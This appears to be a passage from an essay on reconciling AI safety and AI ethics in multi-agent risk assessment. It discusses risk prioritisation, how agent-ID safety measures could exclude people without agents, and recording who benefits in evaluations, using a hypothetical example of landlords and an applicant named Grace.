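Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide between AI safety and AI ethics partly as a struggle over attention and funding, so the worry that catastrophic risk will be neglected is serious. Suppose a team records 500 unfair refusals in a year and no attacks on a power grid by groups of agents. If the team divides its time by number of incidents, it will spend none on the power grid, although one attack could do more damage than all the refusals. The team could avoid this by ranking risks by how much harm they might do, but regulators and journalists may still give more attention to the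 500 cases that have already happened.

Some of the work of assessing multi-agent risk also helps assess fairness. A list of which landlords use which model shows that one fault could stop all letting, and also that an applicant refused by one landlord could be refused by others across the town. Collecting the list for both purposes would take little more effort than collecting it for one.

Safety measures can also create distributive harms. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents IDs, which could make them easier to monitor and trust. If the landlords then accepted applications only from agents with IDs, they might have fewer fraudulent applicants, but Grace couldn't apply at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a real case in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models biased against marginalised groups. They recommend studying how the two fields' safeguards interact and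 who bears any resulting harm. A safety team that left all fairness questions to others could easily miss such effects.

Adding fairness to a taxonomy could also achieve very little if every category includes a fairness question but the taxonomy offers no method for answering it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers that engaged with the other field mentioned discrimination and related harms more often than papers that didn't (42–50% compared with 35%), but were less likely to discuss ways to measure or reduce unfairness (18–25% compared with 30%). The individual differences weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so this evidence is only suggestive.

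Recording who gets what in every test, including people who have no agent, seems to bring the most benefit for the effort. It doesn't require a new failure mode or an agreed theory of justice, and much of the data would be useful for safety anyway. A fourth failure mode would make more sense where a law or a public body has already set a standard for fairness. Where nobody has, an evaluator can report that half of the applicants without agents got no flat, and the town can decide whether that is unjust.
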